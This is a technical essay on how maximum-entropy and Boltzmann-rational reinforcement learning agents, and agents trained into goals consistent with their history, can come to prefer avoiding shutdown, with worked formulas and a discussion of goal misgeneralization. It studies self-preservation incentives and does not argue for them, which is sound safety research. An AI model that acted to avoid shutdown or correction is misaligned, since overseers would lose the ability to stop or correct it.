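Ziebart and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The model that weights whole routes predicted 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 percent for the model that weights actions, and it also gave the observed routes a higher probability. The difference is small but statistically significant. The drivers knew the city and had a fixed destination, which probably makes it easier to choose a whole route.

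Language models usually produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the usual temperature setting adjusts each token's probabilities separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from applying the same temperature to whole sequences. In their example, the sequences *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, and the temperature is 1/2, which squares the weights. The first token is *a* with probability 0.56 when the temperature is applied to whole sequences. This probability falls to 0.39 when the temperature is applied token by token, because the weights of the two sequences that start with *b* are added before squaring. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, shows that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for two-token sequences.

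Here the local rule gives more weight to the branch with more endings, the reverse of what happens in the fork. A token's probability includes all its possible continuations, whereas Q includes only the best one. So choosing one step at a time doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having many continuations; it depends on how the agent values a step.

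## Maximum-entropy policies

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random but gains nothing from it, whereas maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes randomness part of the objective. At each step the agent receives its reward plus T times the entropy of its choice of action, and it maximizes the expected discounted sum of the two. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities of the available actions. It is ln b when the agent chooses uniformly among b actions, and 0 when it is certain to take one action.

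The optimal policy comes from the soft Bellman equation, which *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) derives:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

probability of a in s = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T)

The sum runs over the actions available in s. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the highest Q, and the soft version approaches this as T falls to 0. At higher temperatures, extra actions make a state more valuable. If b actions all have the same Q, then V is Q + T ln b.

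The last line is the action rule from the previous section with a different Q. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the entropy term as modifying the decision process itself. The agent is therefore solving a different problem, rather than the original one with some noise added.

In the earlier example of an agent that can shut down at any step, the agent stayed at each step with probability 0.71 when it followed the action rule at γ = 0.9 and T = 1, or 0.54 if it foresaw its own later randomness. With the same γ and T, a maximum-entropy agent stays with probability 0.88 if the shutdown state has only one action. It stays more often because it values having a choice, and staying lets it choose again at the next step. At γ = 0.99, the soft Bellman equation has only a long-lived solution, in which the agent lasts about 20,000 steps on average.

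A maximum-entropy agent also varies its randomness from state to state. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained agents to cross a plane while avoiding penalized regions. The maximum-entropy agent moved almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly after passing them. When they added a new obstacle, this agent often got around it, while an ordinary agent always hit it. Adding random noise to the ordinary agent's actions also got it around the obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalized regions.

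### The fork at high temperature

Give the fork's transit state k actions, one for each final state, and give shutdown and every final state a single action. The permanent states then produce no entropy, and the transit state is worth

V(transit) = R(transit) + T ln Σ exp(γ V(final i)/T)

As T rises, each term in the sum approaches 1, so V(transit)/T approaches ln k while V(shutdown)/T approaches 0. Both states are one step away, so the logarithm of the odds of surviving approaches γ ln k, and the odds approach k^γ to 1. The two Boltzmann rules have different limits:

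| Rule | Odds of surviving at very high T | k = 9, γ = 0.5 | k = 9, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rule | k to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy | k^γ to 1 | 3 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Action rule | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In this fork the link with the outcome rule is exact at every temperature. If the outcome rule uses unnormalized returns counted from the step after the start, then

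maximum-entropy odds = (outcome-rule odds)^γ

Raising a number to a positive power doesn't change whether it is above 1, so for every γ above 0, the two rules favour survival for the same reward functions. Discounting only weakens the preference. In the example where shutdown has reward 1 and every other state has 0.8, with γ = 0.5 and T = 1, the agent survives with probability 0.86 under the outcome rule and 0.71 under maximum entropy. Under the action rule, with Q counted from the current step as in the soft Bellman equation, the probability is 0.45.

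The exact link holds only if the branching comes one step after the start. If there are m transit states in a row and all k branches leave from the last one, the high-temperature odds are k^(γ^m). For nine final states behind ten transit states at γ = 0.9, the odds are about 2.2 to 1.

The k in these odds is the number of actions, not destinations. If all k actions at the transit state led to the same final state, the high-temperature odds would still be k^γ to 1, although an optimal agent would gain nothing from the duplicates. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives an undiscounted example in which one path ends directly and n others pass through a shared state. All n + 1 paths earn the same reward, and the agent takes the direct one with probability 1/(n + 1) at every temperature. The paper describes this preference for states with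 many actions as a bias, since the number of actions often reflects how a programmer divided up the controls.

### The survival bonus

In the fork, the agent collects entropy once. An agent that stays in operation can usually keep making choices and collecting entropy, which has a much larger effect.

Suppose shutdown ends the episode, so that everything after it is worth 0. Continuing leads to a state with b actions, all of which keep the agent there, and no state gives any reward. The value v of this state satisfies v = T ln b + γv, so

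v = T ln b / (1 − γ)

Continuing is therefore worth γv and shutting down is worth 0. The odds of continuing are exp(γv/T), which is

b^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1

With no reward, every value is proportional to the temperature T, so T cancels. With four actions, the odds are 4 to 1 at γ = 0.5, 262,144 to 1 at γ = 0.9, and 4^99 (about 4 × 10^59) to 1 at γ = 0.99.

The agent can also keep running for a long time if shutdown stays available as a fifth action at every step. On average, it shuts down after about 18 choices at γ = 0.5 and after about a million at γ = 0.9.

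The entropy bonus doesn't depend on the agent's goal. It is the same for every reward function in an orbit, so it adds to the value of surviving even under those that rank shutdown first. Counting permutations of the reward can't reveal this effect. A maximum-entropy agent may show the same tendency to survive as an optimal one, but because its designers gave it a bonus for continuing to choose among actions.

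### Agents with no reward except entropy

Researchers have built agents with only this motive. The idea goes back to a 2013 proposal by Wissner-Gross and Freer, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for a "causal entropic force" that moves a system towards states with more possible future paths. In one of their examples, the force moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright, because a fallen pole leaves fewer paths open.

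*Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) gives the formula as F = T∇S, where S is the entropy of the paths over a time horizon τ and ∇S points in the direction in which S grows fastest. The horizon sets how far ahead the agent looks, as the discount factor does elsewhere. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) illustrates the principle with two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to one. If all five final options are equally likely, the agent takes the first door with probability 4/5, as it would under the outcome rule at high temperature.

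Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force is zero when time is discrete and the noise is the same in every state, because the entropy of future paths is then the same from every starting point. He argued that the reported behaviour might come entirely from the walls around the system. The survival bonus has the same limitation. If every state has the same number of actions and none is a dead end, an agent that maximizes action entropy moves at random.

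*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of behaviour in which dead ends are central. The agent maximizes the discounted entropy of its future actions and, in some versions, of the resulting states. Death is a state with a single action, so its value is 0. In deterministic environments with b living actions, the paper's equations give the same factor, b^(γ/(1 − γ)).

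One test used a grid of four rooms with food in the corners and a discount factor of 0.99. The entropy agent lost a unit of energy per step and died at zero. A comparison agent received reward for staying alive, and was made to choose a random action 45 percent of the time so that the two survived equally long. The entropy agent visited all four rooms, while the rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source. When the entropy agent's energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness.

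In another test, the agent was a mouse that had to lure a cat away from the food by leading it around an obstacle. The entropy agent went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while the rewarded agent went clockwise in up to 90 percent of its circuits.

These results show that an agent can seek food and flee predators without any reward for doing so. They don't show that entropy is a better motive for survival than reward, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues matched the agents' lifetimes by adding noise to the rewarded agent. The entropy agent also takes risks that an agent trying only to survive would avoid. In the cart-and-pole task, it kept swinging the pole through wide angles, while the rewarded agent held the pole nearly upright, far from the angle at which the episode ended.

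In one version, a room moved the agent at random regardless of its actions. An agent that also valued the entropy of states was drawn to this room, but it spent less time there as γ rose and it became more farsighted, because it couldn't reliably reach food from inside.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the approach to agents that can't see everything. The entropy agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it could tell whether a source held food only by going there. The paper compared it with an active inference agent, which has an explicit preference against running out of energy. When the active inference agent's randomness was set so that the two had similar lifespans, the entropy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference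 agent 3.8 times. The entropy agent stopped wandering and headed for food when it had 15 or fewer of 30 energy units.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute the entropy agent's survival behaviour to fixing the value of terminal states at 0. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that such agents act purposefully because they maximize entropy over the long term rather than greedily at each step. The survival bonus fits both accounts, because it requires a dead end with no choices and disappears at γ = 0.

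### When staying on has a cost

Most tasks that are meant to end charge the agent for each step it takes. Let living cost c per step and keep everything after shutdown at 0. The living state is then worth (T ln b − c)/(1 − γ), and

log-odds of continuing = (γ/(1 − γ)) × (ln b − c/T)

The sign depends on the second factor alone. The agent leans towards continuing if T is above c/ln b and towards shutdown if T is below it. The discount factor determines how strong the push is. For four actions and a cost of 1, the temperature at which the push reverses is about 0.72:

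| T | Odds of continuing, γ = 0.5 | Odds of continuing, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1.8 | 1 to 250 |
| 0.72 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 2,900 to 1 |

So farsightedness does not by itself favour survival here. At T = 0.5, raising γ makes the agent much more likely to shut down.

Experiments with learning agents show the same reversal. Mohammadpour and colleagues trained agents with T = 0.4 and γ = 0.99 on an n-dimensional grid, where the agent has 2n actions and loses 1 per step until it reaches the far corner. At these values, the formula predicts that agents with more than e^2.5 (about 12.2) actions will prefer to keep wandering. That threshold falls between six dimensions (12 actions) and seven (14 actions), and the time the agents took to finish became very large above six dimensions.

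Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found the effect in soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. Their simplest task is a chain of five positions, where each step gives a reward of -0.05 and reaching the last position ends the episode. At T = 0.2, an agent acting at random receives an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, so it has a net gain of about 0.09 per step for as long as it doesn't finish. With T fixed at this level, the agent hardly ever learned to reach the end. When the algorithm lowered T automatically during training, the agent learned to finish, but it took longer than agents without the entropy reward.

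A simulated two-legged robot also learned to prolong its episodes. It was supposed to walk forward, and an episode ended with a penalty if it fell. After about a million training steps, the robot began doing the splits, which kept it from falling or going anywhere while it collected the entropy reward. A million steps later, that reward had become very small, but the robot still hadn't fully recovered.

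Whether the entropy bonus favors longer or shorter episodes can depend on the units used for actions, because entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over the range from −1 to 1 has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69, but rescaling the range to run from −0.25 to 0.25 changes the entropy to about −0.69. The agent then receives a penalty at every step and, as Yu and colleagues note, tends to end the episode too early.

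Lowering T below the reversal point avoids the bonus, but designers may want a high temperature for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the agent's return under the worst reward function in a certain set around the original one. They also prove a weaker guarantee for changes in the environment. In their tests, agents had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary had moved. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded. But the theory and the experiments both tie robustness to a large entropy coefficient, which also makes continuing worthwhile. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that too much entropy can also cause failure in control tasks that require precise actions.

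### Removing the bonus

The survival bonus depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Suppose shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, but where it still has b actions that do nothing. The agent then collects T ln b per step there too, and with no rewards the odds of continuing are 1 to 1. If shutdown has b′ idle actions instead, the odds of continuing are (b/b′)^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent with four actions while running and eight in shutdown would favour shutdown by 512 to 1, although the extra actions have no effect on the world.

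Yu and colleagues tested a version of this change by letting the agent remain at the last position of the chain, where it could keep acting and collecting entropy reward. It now learned to go there directly and stay, as did the agents trained with their two remedies. One remedy subtracts the average entropy reward, so that continuing adds no entropy reward on average. The other leaves entropy out of the values and uses it only to keep the action probabilities spread out at each step. The agent trained with the second remedy is close to the one from the previous section that foresees its own randomness and counts only the reward.

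Mohammadpour and colleagues instead divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. Choosing uniformly at random then gives an entropy bonus of T per step, whether there are two actions or two thousand. This change improved results on a drug-design task in which the agent assembles molecules from fragments and decides when to stop. They report that earlier researchers had left soft Q-learning out of their comparison partly because it was inherently biased toward larger molecules.

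But the correction doesn't remove the survival bonus when shutdown leaves the agent no choices. For any b of at least 2, the corrected odds of continuing rather than shutting down at the first decision are 2^(γ/(1 − γ)):1. At γ = 0.9, the correction reduces the odds for four actions from 262,144:1 to 512:1.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A more thorough change is to replace the entropy reward with a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the agent's own choices. In a deterministic environment the value equation becomes

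V(s) = R(s) + T ln Σ π₀(a|s) exp(γ V(next state)/T)

The weights π₀(a|s) add up to 1 however many actions there are. Without rewards, every state is therefore worth 0 and the agent simply follows the reference policy. If living costs c per step, the odds of continuing are

(odds under the reference policy) × exp(−γc/((1 − γ)T))

The number of actions has dropped out, and no temperature makes the agent more inclined to continue than its reference.

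Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same thing in their setting. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalized agent's reward in a state with b actions is its entropy minus ln b, which is at most 0. The agent moves at random even next to a fatal state. They call this self-defeating, and it is a defect in a theory of lively behaviour, but it is an advantage for someone trying to avoid an unintended survival drive.

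The penalty preserves any tendency to survive that the reference policy already has. In the fork at high temperature, the odds of surviving are 1 to 1 if the reference picks its first move evenly, and k to 1 if it picks evenly among complete plans. If the reference continues 99 times in 100, a strongly penalized agent does too when no reward favors stopping.

Much language-model training uses a penalty of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method of learning from human feedback as a preference reward combined with a KL penalty to a reference model. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines the penalty over whole trajectories, with no discounting between tokens. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/T). Longer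 responses get no bonus for containing more choices, though they may receive a higher reward.

Some developers add an entropy term when they train language models to reason. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that a plain entropy term tended to shorten responses, whereas a term that worked like the survival bonus would be expected to lengthen them, since each extra token is another choice. *TRE* (2026) found that a mild entropy term helped when the maximum response length was short and hurt as that length grew. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual gains as small and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses and the scarcity of good ones.

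The survival bonus is absent, probably because the training described in *TRE* adds an entropy term to the loss at each step, separately from the reward. This term spreads probability across more tokens at the current step but doesn't credit the current choice with the entropy of later ones, so the model has no incentive to prolong the response. The term can also raise the end-of-response token's probability where that was very low, which may be why the responses got shorter.

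## Goals compatible with a training history

The counts so far mostly cover whole orbits. But a trained agent's behavior during training is some evidence about its goal. If the agent collected coins during training, a reward function under which it should have stood still describes that goal poorly, and an orbit can contain many such functions. Excluding them could raise or lower the count, as restricting the allowed utilities did in the Pac-Man example with three endings.

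In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind examine how this kind of restriction affects the count. They divide the environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. They assume that the agent has learned one of these reward functions, which need not be the one its designers used. The goal set replaces Θ, the set of allowed parameters in the retargetability theorem, so an orbit contains only permutations that are still consistent with the training behaviour.

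### Two goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the goal set with CoinRun, a simple video game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. At least two goals fit this training perfectly: getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end.

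The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills and applied them to the wrong goal. A third goal, running towards a tall wall, would also have fitted the training, but the agent's behaviour in further tests was a better match for "move right".

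This experiment is old and used small networks, but later work reproduced the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. It probably picked up most of those coins only because they were in its path.

In principle, a single training level with the coin in the middle removes "get to the right-hand end" from the goal set, since running past the coin is not optimal there. In practice, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough.

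A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits the definition less well. They trained a mouse to find cheese placed somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the training had already contradicted the goal "go to the corner". So an agent can learn a goal outside the goal set.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a proxy goal conflict in 1 percent of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in expected return, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible expected return may produce that agent.

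Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that if this training brings the agent within a small tolerance of the best return, the agent stays within that tolerance after deployment. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but still did so in some cases. The remedy also requires that training can include the situations where the goals conflict, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about a situation absent from training.

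### A new choice about shutdown

In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a state it never visited during training. One of its actions leads to shutdown in a single step, and it can't get back to any training state from there. All rewards are nonnegative. The agent collects the reward of the shutdown state only once, whereas in the fork example it kept collecting it forever. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

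The alternative to shutdown is a recurrent state, which is a state to which some policy returns with certainty. A room in which the agent can stay is the simplest example. Krakovna and Kramar measure how much use the agent can make of such a state by its expected discounted visit count:

V = expected sum over t = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(t−1) × (1 if the agent is in the state at step t, otherwise 0)

The agent's policy here is to go to the state and keep returning to it. If the state is one step away and the agent can stay there, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

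The new state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, and all later rewards share a factor of γ, so we can drop both. Shutting down is then worth R(shutdown). Going to the recurrent state is worth at least V × R(recurrent), because no reward along the way is negative. In the proof, we swap these two rewards and check the three conditions for multiple retargetability.

1. **The swap reverses the choice.** If the agent strictly prefers to shut down, R(shutdown) is greater than V × R(recurrent). When V is greater than 1, R(shutdown) is therefore also greater than R(recurrent). After the swap, going to the recurrent state is worth at least V × R(shutdown), using the old values, and shutting down is worth only R(recurrent). The agent now stays on.
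2. **The new goal still fits the training.** The swap changes only the rewards of states the agent never visited, so it received exactly the same rewards in training under both goals. Its training behaviour also remains optimal, provided it could not have reached the recurrent state from a training state by acting differently.
3. **Different swaps give different goals.** If the agent prefers to shut down, the shutdown state has a higher reward than every recurrent state with V above 1. Each swap moves this highest reward to a different recurrent state, so no two swaps can produce the same reward function.

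For example, suppose γ is 0.9, a room one step away has reward 0.4, and shutdown has reward 5. Shutting down is worth 5 and the room is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, the room is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0.4.

The first condition can fail if V is less than 1. Suppose a distant room has V = 0.5 and reward 4, and shutdown again has reward 5. The agent shuts down, since shutting down is worth 5 and the room is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 4 and the room 2.5, so the agent still shuts down.

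If n recurrent states have a visit count above 1, there are n such swaps, and the retargetability theorem gives an n-to-1 tendency to avoid shutdown within the goal set. Krakovna and Kramar express this as a majority of n/(n + 1), excluding goals that make the agent indifferent. They treat the majority as a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set.

### The discount threshold

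Krakovna and Kramar prove that the visit count of every reachable recurrent state goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so each such state has a threshold value of γ above which it counts towards n. They don't calculate any thresholds, but simple cases are easy to work out.

If the agent needs d steps to reach a state and can then stay there for ever, it collects visits worth γ^(d−1), γ^d, γ^(d+1) and so on. These add up to γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ), so the state qualifies when

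γ^(d−1) > 1 − γ

A state one step away qualifies at every γ above 0. For a state two steps away, γ must be above 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.62 for three steps, 0.82 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred. If the nearest recurrent state is ten steps away and γ is 0.8, no recurrent state qualifies, so n is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Now suppose the new state opens onto a long corridor, and the agent can stop for good at any point along it. The number of stopping places that qualify rises quickly with γ:

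| γ | Qualifying places (n) | Guaranteed majority, n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.957 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.998 |

At γ = 0.99, a single visit to the 459th place counts about 1 percent as much as a visit to the first. But the agent can stay there forever, which is worth 100 times as much as a single visit and just makes up for the delay.

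The discount factor must be higher for states that the agent can't occupy continuously. If the agent can return only every c steps, as on a patrol route, the visit count is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ^c), and the condition becomes γ^(d−1) + γ^c > 1. For a state three steps away that the agent can revisit every ten steps, γ must be above about 0.87, compared with 0.62 if the agent could stay there.

The table gives a lower bound for every orbit, and many orbits exceed it. For example, some goals give one state a positive reward and every other state 0. An agent with such a goal shuts down only if the rewarded state is the shutdown state. At any γ above 0, it avoids shutdown to reach a rewarded stopping place in the corridor, however distant.

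The discount factor matters more when shutdown has a fairly high reward and a distant stopping place has a higher one. Suppose shutdown has reward 5, the 30th stopping place has 8 and everything else has 0. At γ = 0.9, the 30th place has a visit count of about 0.47, so going there is worth 3.8 and the agent shuts down. At γ = 0.99, the visit count is about 75, so the agent goes down the corridor.

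### Noisy choices

Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals compatible with the agent's training history, but they still assume that the agent's policy is optimal for the goal it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli had removed that assumption from the general theorem, which raises the question of whether this application needs it.

Suppose the agent chooses actions with Boltzmann noise, using the action rule with Q as the best return available. If shutdown is more likely than all the other actions combined, it must have the highest Q, so the first half of the swap argument still holds. After the swap, the action that leads towards the recurrent state has a higher Q than shutdown, so it is more likely than shutdown even on its own. The first condition therefore holds at every temperature, with the same threshold for γ. The third also holds, since it depends only on the ordering of the rewards.

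The reversal may be slight, however. In the example with rewards of 5 and 0.4, if the room is the only alternative to shutdown, the swap raises the probability of survival from 0.29 to almost 1 at T = 1, but only from 0.498 to 0.61 at T = 100.

Noise that appears only after training does not affect the second condition. If the agent was also noisy in training, it did not always take the same action in a given state, so the goal set needs a new definition. The set could, for example, contain the reward functions that produce the observed action probabilities. Noise then makes the second condition easier to satisfy. Given enough time, an agent that sometimes tries every action will visit every state it can reach from its training states. It could not have reached any state it never visited, so the rewards of those states did not influence its actions.

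The proof changes more if Q allows for the agent's own later mistakes. The agent can no longer count on reaching a distant room and staying there, so its visit count is lower. Suppose there is one alternative to shutdown, and after taking it the agent faces two actions at every step, a correct one and one that leads to a dead end worth 0. At very high temperature it takes the correct action half the time. The visit count of a stopping place d steps away is then

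(γ/2)^(d−1) / (1 − γ/2)

This is above 1 for d = 1 and below 1 for every larger d, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the number of qualifying places falls from 459 to one. At moderate temperatures the visit count also depends on the rewards, because the agent makes fewer mistakes when mistakes lose more reward. A swap then changes the visit count, so the proof no longer has a fixed threshold.

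### Feasible reward sets

The training-compatible goal set closely resembles the *feasible reward set* in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible reward set as the entire set of objectives that the observed expert may be optimizing.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the set of feasible reward functions by comparing the expert's discounted visits with those of every alternative policy. Each comparison gives one linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy, so any weighted average of two feasible reward functions is also feasible. In CoinRun, for example, a goal that gives part of its reward for the coin and part for reaching the right-hand end fits the training as well as either goal alone.

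Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that generates every feasible reward function when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state (it is not the visit count), and the penalty is 0 for actions the expert takes and at least 0 for all others. Many reward functions therefore remain possible even when the expert's policy is fully known. Krakovna and Kramar attach rewards to states alone, which rules out some of these functions.

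Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, distinguish two versions of the feasible set. The older version requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. Their version, which is closer to the goal set, requires only that the policy earn the highest possible return from its starting point. They prove that what the expert would do in unvisited states doesn't affect their version of the set.

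The *rewards* of unvisited states can still matter, because the expert's actions must be at least as good as the ones it rejected, and a rejected action may lead to an unvisited state. This is why the second step of the proof includes a proviso. Krakovna and Kramar do not state it, but the theorem can fail without it.

Suppose the agent stayed in a hall throughout training, although it could have entered a garden and remained there. In its new state, it can shut down or enter the same garden. No training state is reachable, and at γ = 0.9 the garden has a visit count of 10, so the theorem appears to apply with n = 1. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 20, 400 and 8,000 to the hall, the garden, the shutdown state and the new state. Staying in the hall is optimal in the 12 that give the hall a higher reward than the garden. The theorem would imply that at least as many of these 12 goals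 favour survival as shutdown, but eight give the shutdown state a higher reward than the garden and so favour shutdown, while only four favour survival.

The swap fails because it raises the garden's reward, and if that reward were high enough, the agent would have left the hall during training. Requiring that no qualifying recurrent state was reachable from a training state is enough to rule this out. Shutdown can have been available in training, as long as the agent didn't choose it, because the swap only lowers shutdown's reward.

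With this repair, the argument also holds when training is imperfect. *Reward Compatibility* defines a feasible set for experts whose return falls short of the best possible by an amount within a known range. If we define the goal set in the same way, it may cover the mouse that kept heading for the corner. When neither the recurrent state nor the shutdown state was reachable in training, a swap doesn't change any training return, so the agent's shortfall stays the same and the new goal remains in the set.

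### What behaviour reveals about the discount factor

Krakovna and Kramar treat γ as a known feature of the environment. It determines how many recurrent states qualify and also affects which goals are compatible with the training history. Suppose that in training the agent settled in a room one step away, with reward a, when it could have passed through two states with reward 0 to a room three steps away, with reward b. This choice is optimal if a is at least γ²b. At γ = 0.5, b can be up to four times a, while at γ = 0.99 it can be only about 2 percent larger than a. If the agent had chosen the distant room instead, raising γ would have enlarged the set of compatible goals.

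An observer who does not know γ must consider pairs of a reward function and a discount factor, so Xu and colleagues extend the feasible set to include such pairs. They also claim that the number of policies that are optimal for some reward function grows with γ, starting from a single policy at γ = 0. This can't be right under their definition, because at γ = 0 any policy that picks one action in each state is optimal for a reward function that assigns 1 to those actions and 0 to all others.

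Inferring a reward function with the wrong discount factor can lead to large errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a reward function inferred at one discount factor need not have the right optimal policies at another, except in environments where actions make no difference. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents. The distance between the inferred and true reward functions, on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, can be as large as 1 even if the two discount factors are almost equal.

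The reason is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each transition. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. The behaviour of all three kinds of agent therefore stays the same, and an observer can't tell whether the shaping is there. But suppose someone infers the reward at γ₁ and uses it at γ₂. The additions then no longer cancel, and what remains is

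(γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s)

for every later visit to a state s, discounted at γ₂. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, a state with Φ = 1,000 loses 10 units of reward per visit. Since Φ can be as large as we like, a tiny difference between the discount factors is enough to change which policies are optimal.

Shaping makes rewards depend on transitions, so most shaping is impossible when rewards depend only on states, as they do in Krakovna and Kramar's work. But changing the rewards can still offset a change in the discount factor. In the original fork, changing the three rewards made the agent survive at γ = 0.1, as it had at γ = 0.9 with the original rewards.

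More varied evidence can narrow the set of compatible goals. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that for agents with an entropy bonus, behaviour under two different known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies a shared reward function up to a constant.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider the case where the discount factors are unknown. If an observer assumes the wrong discount factors for such agents, either no reward function reproduces the behaviour, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts who shared a reward function, only a small range of discount factors fitted the behaviour.

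A single trained agent doesn't provide several experts with the same goal but different horizons. It may not even have a discount factor in the usual sense. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that all the earlier work on identifying rewards assumed exponential discounting, in which γ is constant. Krakovna and Kramar make the same assumption.

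In their theorem, n depends on γ, so if γ is unknown, n is too. Suppose an agent's training only offered a choice between two rooms, each one step away, and the agent always settled in the same one. If that room has the higher reward, the choice is optimal at every γ above 0, so we can't infer the agent's horizon from its training record. When the agent first encounters the long corridor, the guaranteed ratio in favour of survival could be 1 to 1 or 459 to 1, depending on γ.

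## Assumptions about shutdown, reward signs and reachable states

The 459-to-1 guarantee depends on how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown as well as on γ. At the end of *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, they list assumptions they would like future work to relax, including nonnegative rewards, a high discount factor and a new state from which the agent can't get back to any training state. They also assume, but don't list, that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

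### How long shutdown pays

Turner and colleagues instead assume that the agent collects the shutdown reward at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, a shutdown reward of 5 is worth 50 under this convention, compared with 5 under Krakovna and Kramar's.

The proof's swap of rewards between shutdown and a room works because the room has a higher discounted visit count. If shutdown pays at every step, no state can have a higher count than shutdown. A room one step away has the same count, so the swap still works for it at every γ above 0. A room d steps away has a lower count, and multiplying all returns by (1 − γ) gives:

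before the swap: R(shutdown) against at least γ^(d−1) × R(room)

after the swap: R(room) against at least γ^(d−1) × R(shutdown)

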